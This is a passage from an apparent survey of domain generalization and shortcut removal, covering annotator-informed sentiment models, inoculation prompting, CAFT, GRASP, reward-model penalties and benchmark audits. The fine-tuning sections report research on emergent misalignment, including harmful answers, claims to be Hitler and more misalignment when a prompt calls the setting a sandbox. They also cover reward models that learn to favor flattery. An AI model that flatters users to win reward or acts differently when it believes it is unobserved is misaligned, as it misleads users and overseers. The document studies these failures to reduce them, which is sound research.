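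$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

The division by two comes from using how often two descriptions lead to different labels in place of how often the informed rule disagrees with the pooled rule. Suppose the informed rule gives the same label as the pooled rule for a share $\pi$ of the descriptions. Two random descriptions both lead to that label with probability $\pi^2$, so they lead to different labels with probability at most $1-\pi^2=(1+\pi)(1-\pi)\le 2(1-\pi)$. The pooled rule therefore disagrees with the informed rule at least half as often as two random descriptions lead to different labels.

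Suppose half of all annotators label a sentence positive with 90% probability, and the other half label it negative with 90% probability. Any rule that ignores the annotator's type is wrong 50% of the time, because both labels are equally likely overall. The best rule that uses the type is wrong 10% of the time, so the gain is 40 points. The margin is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, and two random annotators are of different types half the time, so the simple bound guarantees a gain of at least $0.8\times 0.5/2=20$ points. The first bound gives the full 40, because the pooled rule disagrees with the informed rule for half of the annotators whichever label it picks.

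The simple bound is closer when one type is rare.

| Share of the rarer type | Error of the pooled rule | Error of the informed rule | Actual gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 10% | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 30.0% | 10% | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 18.0% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Knowing the annotator's type improves accuracy only if the types differ in their most likely label for some sentences. If one type calls a sentence positive 90% of the time and the other 60%, "positive" is the best guess for both.

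The description also has to be informative. Suppose the two types are again equally common, but the developer knows only an annotator's age group, which indicates the right type 80% of the time. The best rule is then right with probability $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=74\%$. Its 26% error is between the pooled rule's 50% and the 10% of a rule that uses the true type.

These results concern the best possible rules, and they assume that new domains and their descriptions come from the same distribution as the old ones. They don't show that a network trained on a limited number of domains will learn how descriptions relate to labels. A network can learn to use the description badly and have a higher error than it would without it, even though an extra input can't raise the lowest achievable error.

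### When one rule fits every domain

If the same label is the best guess for an input in every domain, the pooled and informed rules are identical and a description can't lower the minimum error. Zhu and colleagues say the main domain generalization benchmarks meet this condition, and that this is why standard training is so hard to beat on them. In PACS, for example, the best label for a drawing of a giraffe is "giraffe" whether the drawing comes from the sketches or the cartoons. The first version of their paper described these benchmarks as cases of covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. The later version requires only that one rule be best in every domain. This weaker condition holds for the annotators who say "positive" 90% and 60% of the time, although their label probabilities differ.

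This explains why treating the domains differently doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether training on three domains will find the rule that fits all of them. Better pretrained weights and weight averaging raised accuracy on PACS without using domain information, so standard training had not found the best rule.

Colored MNIST does have posterior drift, because the best guess for a red image of a low digit changes in the reversed domain. A description of the domain would probably still not help. Following color is the best rule in both training domains, so the training data contain no case where the description should change the prediction.

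A description can still help a simple model when one rule fits every domain. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, inputs in one domain lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1, while inputs in the other lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. A linear classifier that sees only the input has a single threshold. If the first domain supplies 60% of the data, its best threshold is 1, which misclassifies half of the second domain, an overall error of 20%. With the domain as a second input, the classifier can shift its threshold and make no errors. A more flexible model doesn't need the description, because the input already reveals the domain. Zhu and colleagues prove that the advantage vanishes as the models become flexible enough to represent any rule.

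They tested this on PACS with descriptions such as "an oil painting" and "a pencil sketch". A frozen language model turned each description into numbers, a frozen image model did the same for each picture, and they trained a linear classifier on both. The table gives average test-domain accuracy without and with the description.

| Image model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 → 95.4 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.6 |
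| DINOv2 | 87.6 → 89.0 | 93.8 → 94.1 | 96.1 → 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 91.3 → 94.0 | 95.4 → 96.2 |

The gain was smaller for the large model than for the small one in all three families, as predicted. But large models make fewer errors, so they have less room to improve. With DINOv3, the description removed about 20% of the small model's errors and 17% of the large model's. The medium DINOv3 model is an exception, with the largest gain of any model. Nearly all of that gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

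In a linear classifier, the description can only shift each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image in the domain. The classifier also never sees the test domain's description during training, so it has to extrapolate that amount from the three descriptions it did see. Most gains were small, which is unsurprising given these limits.

### The sentiment experiment

The sentiment data come from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). Zhu and colleagues trained on 59,235 labels that 1,481 annotators gave to short texts from an existing sentiment collection. They tested on 1,419 labels that 878 annotators gave to blog posts about age. For the informed model, they added facts about the annotator, such as age and the region where the person grew up, to the text, then fine-tuned BERT in the usual way.

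| Method | What it sees when it predicts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | text | 49.1 ± 0.4 |
| IRM | text | 48.1 ± 0.7 |
| GroupDRO | text | 49.1 ± 0.1 |
| CORAL | text | 48.4 ± 0.2 |
| D3G | text and annotator profile | 54.2 ± 0.4 |
| Domain-informed ERM | text and annotator profile | 90.5 ± 0.2 |

IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL use domain labels only in training, so the models they produce also have to make the same prediction for every annotator. An invariance penalty is a particularly poor fit here because, in the example with two opposite types of annotator, only an undecided prediction suits both equally well.

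Label counts from the same dataset put an upper limit on the accuracy of a text-only model. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, count about 14,100 texts, of which only 892 received the same label from all their annotators. About 6,700 received two different labels, 5,700 three and 800 four. Each text has at most five annotators, so if it received three different labels, its most common label matches at most three of the five. Across all texts, a rule that ignores the annotator can match at most about 71% of the labels. The text-only methods were far below that limit, and the informed model was well above it.

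D3G, which Yao, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2024), uses the same profiles in a different way. It trains a separate predictor $h_d$ for each training domain on top of a shared network. For a new input, it combines their predictions with weights that depend on the description:

$$f(x,m)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d(m)\,h_d(x).$$

If an annotator's profile resembled those of three training annotators, D3G would base its prediction mostly on those three. This method suits problems with a few domains and plenty of data in each. On the sentiment data, D3G needs 1,481 predictors, each trained on about 40 labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute its weaker results to this scarcity. Domain-informed ERM trains one network on all the labels, so it can use what it learns from one annotator to make predictions for others with similar profiles.

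### Known annotators and new ones

The 90.5% probably does not measure accuracy on new domains. Deng and colleagues count 1,481 annotators in the whole dataset, with an average of 41 labels each, which matches the training and test labels combined. The training set already contains 1,481 annotators, so the 878 test annotators must be among them. Deng and colleagues also use training and test sets of the same sizes and state that the same people appear in both.

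Their own experiments show how much this matters. They added two learned lists of numbers to BERT's input. One is unique to each annotator. The other summarizes the annotator's rating habits by averaging numbers that represent the labels they gave to other texts. They tested the model on new texts labeled by annotators in the training data and, separately, on texts labeled by annotators who weren't in it. The table gives accuracy with the text alone and with both lists added.

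| Dataset | Known annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1 → 64.6 | 43.9 → 37.9 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 63.0 → 69.9 | 62.9 → 62.0 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 40.8 → 44.4 | 40.8 → 40.3 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 → 75.8 | 74.9 → 74.2 |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3 → 53.9 | 54.3 → 53.5 |

Information about the annotator improved results on four of the five datasets for annotators seen in training, but on none of them for new annotators. Deng and colleagues call the loss on new annotators minimal, which is fair for every dataset except sentiment, where accuracy fell by six points. For annotators seen in training in the sentiment data, ignoring the text and always predicting the annotator's most frequent label scored 49.5%, about the same as the text-only models.

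A new annotator has no learned list of this kind, but a description such as their age means the same thing as it does for anyone else. A model given profiles might therefore do better on new people than the model that Deng and colleagues tested.

The 90.5% accuracy is hard to explain even for known annotators. A model can be right that often only if the most likely label, given the sentence and the annotator's profile, has an average probability of at least 90.5%. Two people with the same profile who rated the same sentence independently would then agree at least $0.905^2\approx 82\%$ of the time. That is high for a five-point scale and a dataset where only 6% of texts received a unanimous label. Either a few demographic facts account for most of the disagreement, or the profiles are so detailed that they identify individuals, in which case the network could learn each person's habits from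 about 40 training labels.

But the lists of numbers that Deng and colleagues used also identify individuals, and BERT reached only 64.6% with them on what appears to be the same split. Part of the 26-point difference may arise because profiles let the network share information between similar people. Training settings may also contribute, and neither paper isolates the cause. Deng and colleagues did not put profiles into the text, so their results are a comparison on the same data, not a replication. A direct test would train on some annotators' profiles and measure accuracy on other annotators.

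### Amazon reviews

In the Amazon experiment, the task was to predict a review's star rating, and each reviewer was a domain. Zhu and colleagues trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers and tested on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 new reviewers. The description was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. The idea is that how people write gives some indication of how generously they rate.

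| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 0.8 |
| D3G | 71.8 ± 0.1 | 54.7 ± 0.0 |
| Domain-informed ERM | 73.4 ± 0.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 |

If the error figures are standard errors, each lead over standard training is only slightly larger than one standard error. Other experiments make a small real gain more likely. Adding a summary of the reviewer's other reviews raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four combinations of two frozen language models with two kinds of simple classifier on top. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO scored 0.9 to 2.0 points below standard training on the dataset's official leaderboard, which uses a smaller language model than the one in the table.

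The gain is probably small because a review's text usually reveals its rating, and the reviewer's style adds little. In terms of the bound, this means the best guess rarely changes with the reviewer, or changes mainly where the margin is small. The gain could also be small because 20 reviews are too weak a description of someone's rating habits, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

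### Information at prediction time

To make predictions in a new domain, domain-informed ERM needs a description of that domain in the same form as the training descriptions. It also needs enough training domains to learn how the descriptions relate to the label. Three drawing styles are too few, though a thousand reviewers may be enough.

Descriptions of annotators are not always available. Of the five datasets with many annotators that Deng and colleagues collected, only the sentiment data include public demographic information, and collecting more raises privacy concerns. A sentiment model that needs an annotator's profile predicts how a particular person would rate a text. A company that wants a single label for each customer comment has no annotator to describe, so it would have to decide whose opinion the label should represent.

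The 20 extra reviews in the Amazon experiment are unlabelled inputs from the test domain. The usual definition of domain generalization excludes such inputs, so some researchers would call this a different problem. It resembles unsupervised domain adaptation, but Zhu and colleagues point out that adaptation methods use data from the target domain during training and typically need a separate model for each target, while domain-informed ERM trains one model and gives it a new description for each new domain. An early version of domain generalization also included inputs from the new domain. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied how to generalize from several related classification tasks to a new unlabelled sample.

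The comparison with standard training on the text alone measures the value of the description more than that of a training method. D3G is the only other method in these experiments that received the same information, and on Amazon it did no better than standard training without the description. A developer who already has such information, for example a hospital's scanner model or a customer's earlier reviews, can easily try adding it to the input. The test should use domains held out of training, because the sentiment results for known annotators are little evidence of how well the model will do for new ones.

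## Fine-tuning language models when the shortcut can be named

Domain-informed ERM also needs its description at prediction time, but inoculation prompting describes the shortcut only during training. It is one of several recent methods for fine-tuning language models, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. That dataset can contain shortcuts too. For example, every restaurant review that mentions ambiance might have a high rating, or people who compared a chatbot's answers might have preferred the flattering ones.

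Researchers do not present these fine-tuning methods as domain generalization. Most of their experiments use a single training set without domain labels, which rules out penalties that compare training domains, such as the IRM penalty applied to frozen text features. The methods rely on what the model learned in pretraining and, in most cases, on the developer's ability to name the shortcut.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

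Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned. They filtered the training set so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this relation. The score is the accuracy on each rating, averaged over the five ratings and at least ten training runs.

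No training review breaks the rule, so GroupDRO would have no counterexamples to give more weight. Inoculation prompting leaves the reviews and ratings unchanged and adds a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." At test time, the developer drops the sentence or replaces it with a reminder that ratings run from 0 to 4 regardless of category.

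The inoculated model did much better on the reversed reviews than both the ordinary fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues show these accuracies only as bars, without numerical values. Their plot of accuracy by prompt runs from 50% to 70%, so the gain was probably no more than about 20 points.

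Two control prompts named the wrong concept, telling the model that reviews in the "food" or "shoe size" category had higher sentiment. They did much worse than the prompts that named ambiance. Changing only the test prompt made little difference. In a second version of the experiment, food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list topics, so the cue was harder to spot. Inoculation again beat all the baselines.

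### Why naming the shortcut helps

Wichers and colleagues suggest that if the model already shows the unwanted behavior when the prompt asks for it, training has no reason to build that behavior into the model. They put this in a formula. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait under prompt $C$. $M_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $M_1$ the model afterwards, $C_0$ is the neutral prompt and $C_s$ the prompt used in training, and $T^*$ is the level of the trait that the training data reward. If training reaches that level, then

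$$T(M_1,C_0)-T(M_0,C_0)=k\,\big(T^*-T(M_0,C_s)\big),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the neutral one.

Suppose a model's reliance on the ambiance cue is 20 out of 100 before fine-tuning, and the training data reward a reliance of 80. The table gives the model's reliance under the neutral prompt after fine-tuning.

| Reliance that the training prompt elicits beforehand | If everything carries over ($k=1$) | If half carries over ($k=0.5$) |
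|---|---|---|
| 20 (irrelevant prompt) | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.5 |

The formula predicts that prompts which elicit more of the behavior beforehand protect better against it. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 in the sentiment experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings (cheating on coding tests, agreeing with users about math, and writing abusive Reddit replies). One exception was a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, for which prompts that elicited no cheating still worked.

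Training will also teach less of the skill the developer wants if the prompt happens to elicit that skill. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, but inoculating against playfulness also blocked empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

### Does the prompt need to name the shortcut?

The first row of the table shows a weakness in the evidence. If $k$ is below 1, even an irrelevant training prompt appears to reduce the shortcut, because the model has tied part of what it learned to that prompt. The wanted skill would appear weaker for the same reason. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested for this in seven setups from earlier work. Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in several setups but strengthened some in one. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the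 wanted trait as well. Using thousands of rephrased prompts usually restored the wanted trait, but in most setups it also restored the unwanted one.

Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the reported effect comes from the change of prompt between training and test, but they cannot say how much. They used one random seed per result and did not test the sentiment task. On that task, the wrong-concept controls also changed the prompt but did much worse, so the change of prompt is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The inoculated model also beat the model before fine-tuning, so the wanted skill carried over to the neutral prompt.

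Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on a larger model, GPT-4.1, and on different tasks. One was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced such answers in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A placebo prompt about writing code, worded much like an effective one but without mentioning errors, did not help. In another experiment, the training examples were in Spanish and capital letters. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it answer in English but also weakened its learning of capitals.

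Both 2025 papers cover only supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. Even there, prompts can still bring out the unwanted behavior. In the sentiment experiment, the inoculated model relied more on ambiance than the ordinary one when the test prompt told it to. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), but did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. More worrying for developers, some harmless-looking system prompts also raised the rate of misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same problem with a variant of the method. Its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the prompt described the setting as a sandbox.

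The prompts did little harm to ordinary performance in the 2025 experiments. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss when they used the prompts on data without the shortcut, although instruction-following fell in the Reddit setting. However, the developer must know the shortcut in advance and find wording that elicits it. Replacing "behave as if" with "respond as if" made one prompt far less effective. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

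### Removing a concept from the network's activations

A developer who can find the unwanted concept inside the network doesn't need a prompt that elicits it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The method has two main steps:

1. Find directions that represent the unwanted concept. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features.
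2. During fine-tuning, remove those directions from the activations. For a direction $v$ of length one, an activation $h$ becomes $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$.

If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. The later layers receive nothing along $v$, so the model cannot use the concept there to reduce the training loss and has to fit the data some other way.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) list CAFT's results on a coding model with 32 billion parameters in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The training task is to write insecure code, so a higher score is better. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 39.9%. The second column gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers.

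| Method | Misaligned answers | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The better CAFT version removed seven eighths of the misaligned answers but lost nine points on the task, about a sixth of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The CAFT figures appear to come from earlier published work, so small differences from the other rows mean little. The method requires labels for the concept, so a developer has to know what to look for. It can also remove information the task needs, because it deletes the whole direction, even where the pretrained model used it legitimately.

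### Finding the shortcut without being told

GRASP, the method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose, needs no label for the shortcut. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction $\Delta W$ at many places in the network. GRASP works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. At each place, split $\Delta W$ into a sum of simple patterns, each pairing one input direction $v$ with one output direction $u$, and keep only the largest pattern, $uv^\top$.
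3. Discard the fine-tuned corrections and start again, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$ before the update:

$$g\ \leftarrow\ g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

The brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are both $(1,0)$, this step sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The pretrained weights keep their component along the pattern, and training cannot add to it.

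The largest pattern is the shortcut only under certain conditions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the shortcut pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many different ways. They then prove that the match between the pattern found and the true shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

$$1-\frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}-\text{a term that shrinks with more data}.$$

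Here $\bar\alpha_S$ is the average strength of the shortcut's push, $\|\mu_T\|$ is the strength of the task's average push, and $r_T$ is the number of patterns the task is spread over. With 16 task patterns and plenty of data, the guarantee is 0.9 if the shortcut's push is five times as strong as the task's, 0.5 if the two are equal, and zero if the shortcut's is half as strong.

On insecure code, GRASP removed every misaligned answer, but it needed a third pass through the data to come within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on the task. After two passes, it scored slightly below one of the CAFT versions. Because the first stage is a full fine-tuning run, training took about five passes in total.

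The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 2.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning with GRASP. Both versions scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the training data. Removing the same direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, left 1.3% misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85, so neither this method nor GRASP was better on both measures.

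The third dataset contained financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say GRASP also improved financial performance, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained model scored 1.69 out of 5 on financial content, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after GRASP. The pretrained model therefore did better than both fine-tuned models on both measures. The tables for the three experiments give no run-to-run variation.

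GRASP guarantees nothing useful when the task is simple, because the largest pattern may be the task itself. The same is true when pretraining has already linked the shortcut to the task, because the shortcut then causes only small updates. The theory does not cover cues that appear in only some examples, such as the mention of ambiance in a review. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect the patterns and judge whether they are worth removing, so the method reduces but does not eliminate the need to know the shortcut.

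### Reward models that favor flattery or length

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If people tended to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns this and the chatbot exploits it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (a different group from the one behind Causal Balancing), add an invariance penalty to the reward model. They sort answers into bins by the unwanted attribute, such as length, and minimize

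$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$, and $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The first term is the usual training loss. The second uses the distance from the matched penalties described earlier and is zero if rewards are distributed alike in every bin. An "unconditional" version applies the penalty overall, and a "conditional" version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

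In their flattery test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model and drew 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. That share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. Under the causal conditions of Veitch and colleagues, the conditional penalty would be the recommended choice here, because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred.

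The measure can make a small improvement look large. If the chance of the phrase were the same for every prompt, a fall from 99.8% to 96.8% in the share of individual answers containing it would be enough to produce the drop from 92.67% to 19.78%. The true fall may be much larger, but the reported figures don't show whether it is. The user's suggested answer was also correct in the training prompts, so the test measures how the model phrases its answers more than its willingness to endorse mistakes.

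A second experiment filtered three collections of reviews so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The table gives the average accuracy in judging the sentiment of reviews that mention a topic. The figures in brackets are the average size of the bias toward one label when the topic is present, where zero is best.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
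|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and services (Yelp) | 70.1 (13.9) | 97.7 (3.8) | 98.6 (0.6) |
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9 (18.2) | 88.0 (11.7) | 57.6 (6.2) |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0 (9.9) | 65.3 (2.3) | 82.4 (1.8) |

The conditional penalty reduced the bias most on all three collections, but it lowered accuracy on film reviews by 16 points. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on film reviews by 14 points and lowered it on shoes by about two. A developer would need test data to know which version to use. The ordinary reward model's accuracy is low for a choice between positive and negative, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

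In Wang and colleagues' plots of the length results, both versions of the penalty gave a better trade-off than an ordinary reward model with a simple deduction for long answers, and a stronger penalty moved shorter answers up the ranking. In a test of discrimination between demographic groups, the average bias score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. The answers lost little general quality, as judged by GPT-4. The experiments with these penalties all used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether the gains hold in larger models.

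To use the penalty, the developer must name and measure the attribute but need not know the direction of the bias. This can help because the bias does not always favor long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested reward models on mathematical reasoning and found that the baselines gave markedly lower rewards to longer answers. A fixed deduction for length would have made that bias worse. The paper's method, CausalRM, separates the features that should determine the reward from those that should not, and its rewards varied much less with length.

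## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The table gives one result from each case. Wins are in percentage points over standard training, and the Waterbirds figures refer to worst-group accuracy.

| Case and method | Extra information | What changes at test | Data used to choose settings | Win | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, IRM | domain labels | color reverses its link to the label | test domain | 29.8 | training-domain selection |
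| Planted shortcuts in text, IRM | domain labels | the shortcut reverses | test domain | 7 to 58 | a shortcut equally strong in all training domains |
| DomainBed, CORAL | domain labels | mostly image style or camera | training domains | 0.9 | class proportions that differ between domains |
| DomainBed, SWAD | none | mostly image style or camera | training domains | 2.7 | a baseline that already averages weights |
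| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | group labels | the mix of groups | validation data with group labels | 27.7 in 2019, 1.6 in 2021 | a well-tuned baseline or balanced data |
| Toy photographs, matched penalty | each image's lighting and the cause of its link to the label | lighting loses its link to the label | test distribution | 19.9 | a wrong account of the cause |
| Sentiment labels, domain-informed ERM | annotator profiles, also at prediction time | the correct label | no penalty to set | 41.4 for known annotators | one label that suits every annotator |
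| Restaurant reviews, inoculation prompting | the name of the shortcut | the shortcut reverses | six prompts compared on test data | probably under 20 | a prompt that names the wrong feature |

In five of the eight cases (Colored MNIST, the text shortcuts, Waterbirds, the toys and the restaurant reviews), standard training relied on a shortcut that later reversed or stopped working, and the developer had information that helped to expose it. Domain generalization methods beat standard training by the most where the true signal was hard to detect, as when Grunenwald and colleagues trained on professions with similar biographies.

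Extra data can expose a shortcut as effectively as a method can. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. The methods' worst accuracy across domains stayed far below their median accuracy when color matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, but came much closer to the median when color pointed to the wrong label 80% of the time.

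In the sentiment data, a profile helps because it changes which answer is correct, and there is no shortcut to remove. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that annotators disagree on about 40% of the labels.

CORAL and SWAD don't fit the pattern well. SWAD's win depends on lower variance, and CORAL's depends on similar class proportions across domains. Both wins are small, but they hold when settings are chosen using only data from the training domains. The larger wins on Colored MNIST, text and the toy problems came from settings chosen with data that a developer usually lacks.

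### Which test sets can show a win

*Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) divides the causal structures that researchers have studied into two groups. Standard training already finds features that work in every domain in the first group but not in the second, and only in the second can a method do better by removing shortcuts. On a benchmark drawn from the first group, even a very good method would only match standard training.

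Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this problem. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test set is useful only if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in the test domain or the shortcut's signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

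Colored MNIST shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a model follows color on a share $s$ of images and digit shape on the rest. Color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%. If color matches in a share $q$ of test images, the model's accuracies are

$$\text{training domains: } 0.75+0.10\,s,\qquad\text{test domain: } 0.75+(q-0.75)\,s.$$

| Color matches the label at test | Shape rule | Color rule | Models with higher training-domain accuracy do |
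|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 85% | better at test |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | better at test |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | equally well at test |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | worse at test |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | worse at test |

In the second row, the color shortcut is weaker, but a method that removes it still loses by five points. Removing color can improve test accuracy only if color becomes less reliable than shape in the test set.

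The last column also gives a way to audit a benchmark. Researchers train many models and check whether those with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on the test domain. They call a strong positive relation "accuracy on the line". Formally, with $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, every model $f$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon,$$

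where ID is in-distribution data, OOD is the test domain, $a$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. With $a=2$, a model with 97.7% in-distribution accuracy would have about 84.1% on the test domain. A negative $a$ means that better models in training are worse at test.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that a test set meeting their conditions should not have accuracy on the line, but they find that most leading benchmarks do. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and that the researchers also found shortcuts in CivilComments. By the stated condition, Colored MNIST qualifies when the reversed domain is the test domain, as do the text datasets with reversed shortcuts. Waterbirds also qualifies because the background no longer predicts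 the bird at test.

The audit can miss a harmful shortcut in the test set. Models also differ in general quality, for example in their pretraining, and a better network may do better everywhere even if a shortcut reverses. The relation across such models can therefore be positive even when the test set contains a harmful shortcut.

### Failures hidden by averages

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shortcuts inside test sets that have accuracy on the line overall. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

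1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the training domains, up to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which in-distribution accuracy and test accuracy have the lowest correlation, then check the result on models that took no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

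| Dataset | Test examples | Subset where better models do worse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all test images and −0.60 on the subset. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. The result held when the search and the check used different families of networks, although the correlation became weaker.

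These subsets do not prove that the models used shortcuts. The search looks for examples on which better models do worse, which can include wrongly labelled images, because a better model is more likely to predict the true class and be marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the most often misclassified examples have a correlation near zero, so difficulty and noise are not the cause. That is stronger evidence against uniformly hard examples than against wrong labels. A subset's accuracy is also an average, so not all 55,000 X-rays need to show the inverse pattern. There is some clinical evidence for shortcuts, though, since models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

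### How much of the record the benchmarks explain

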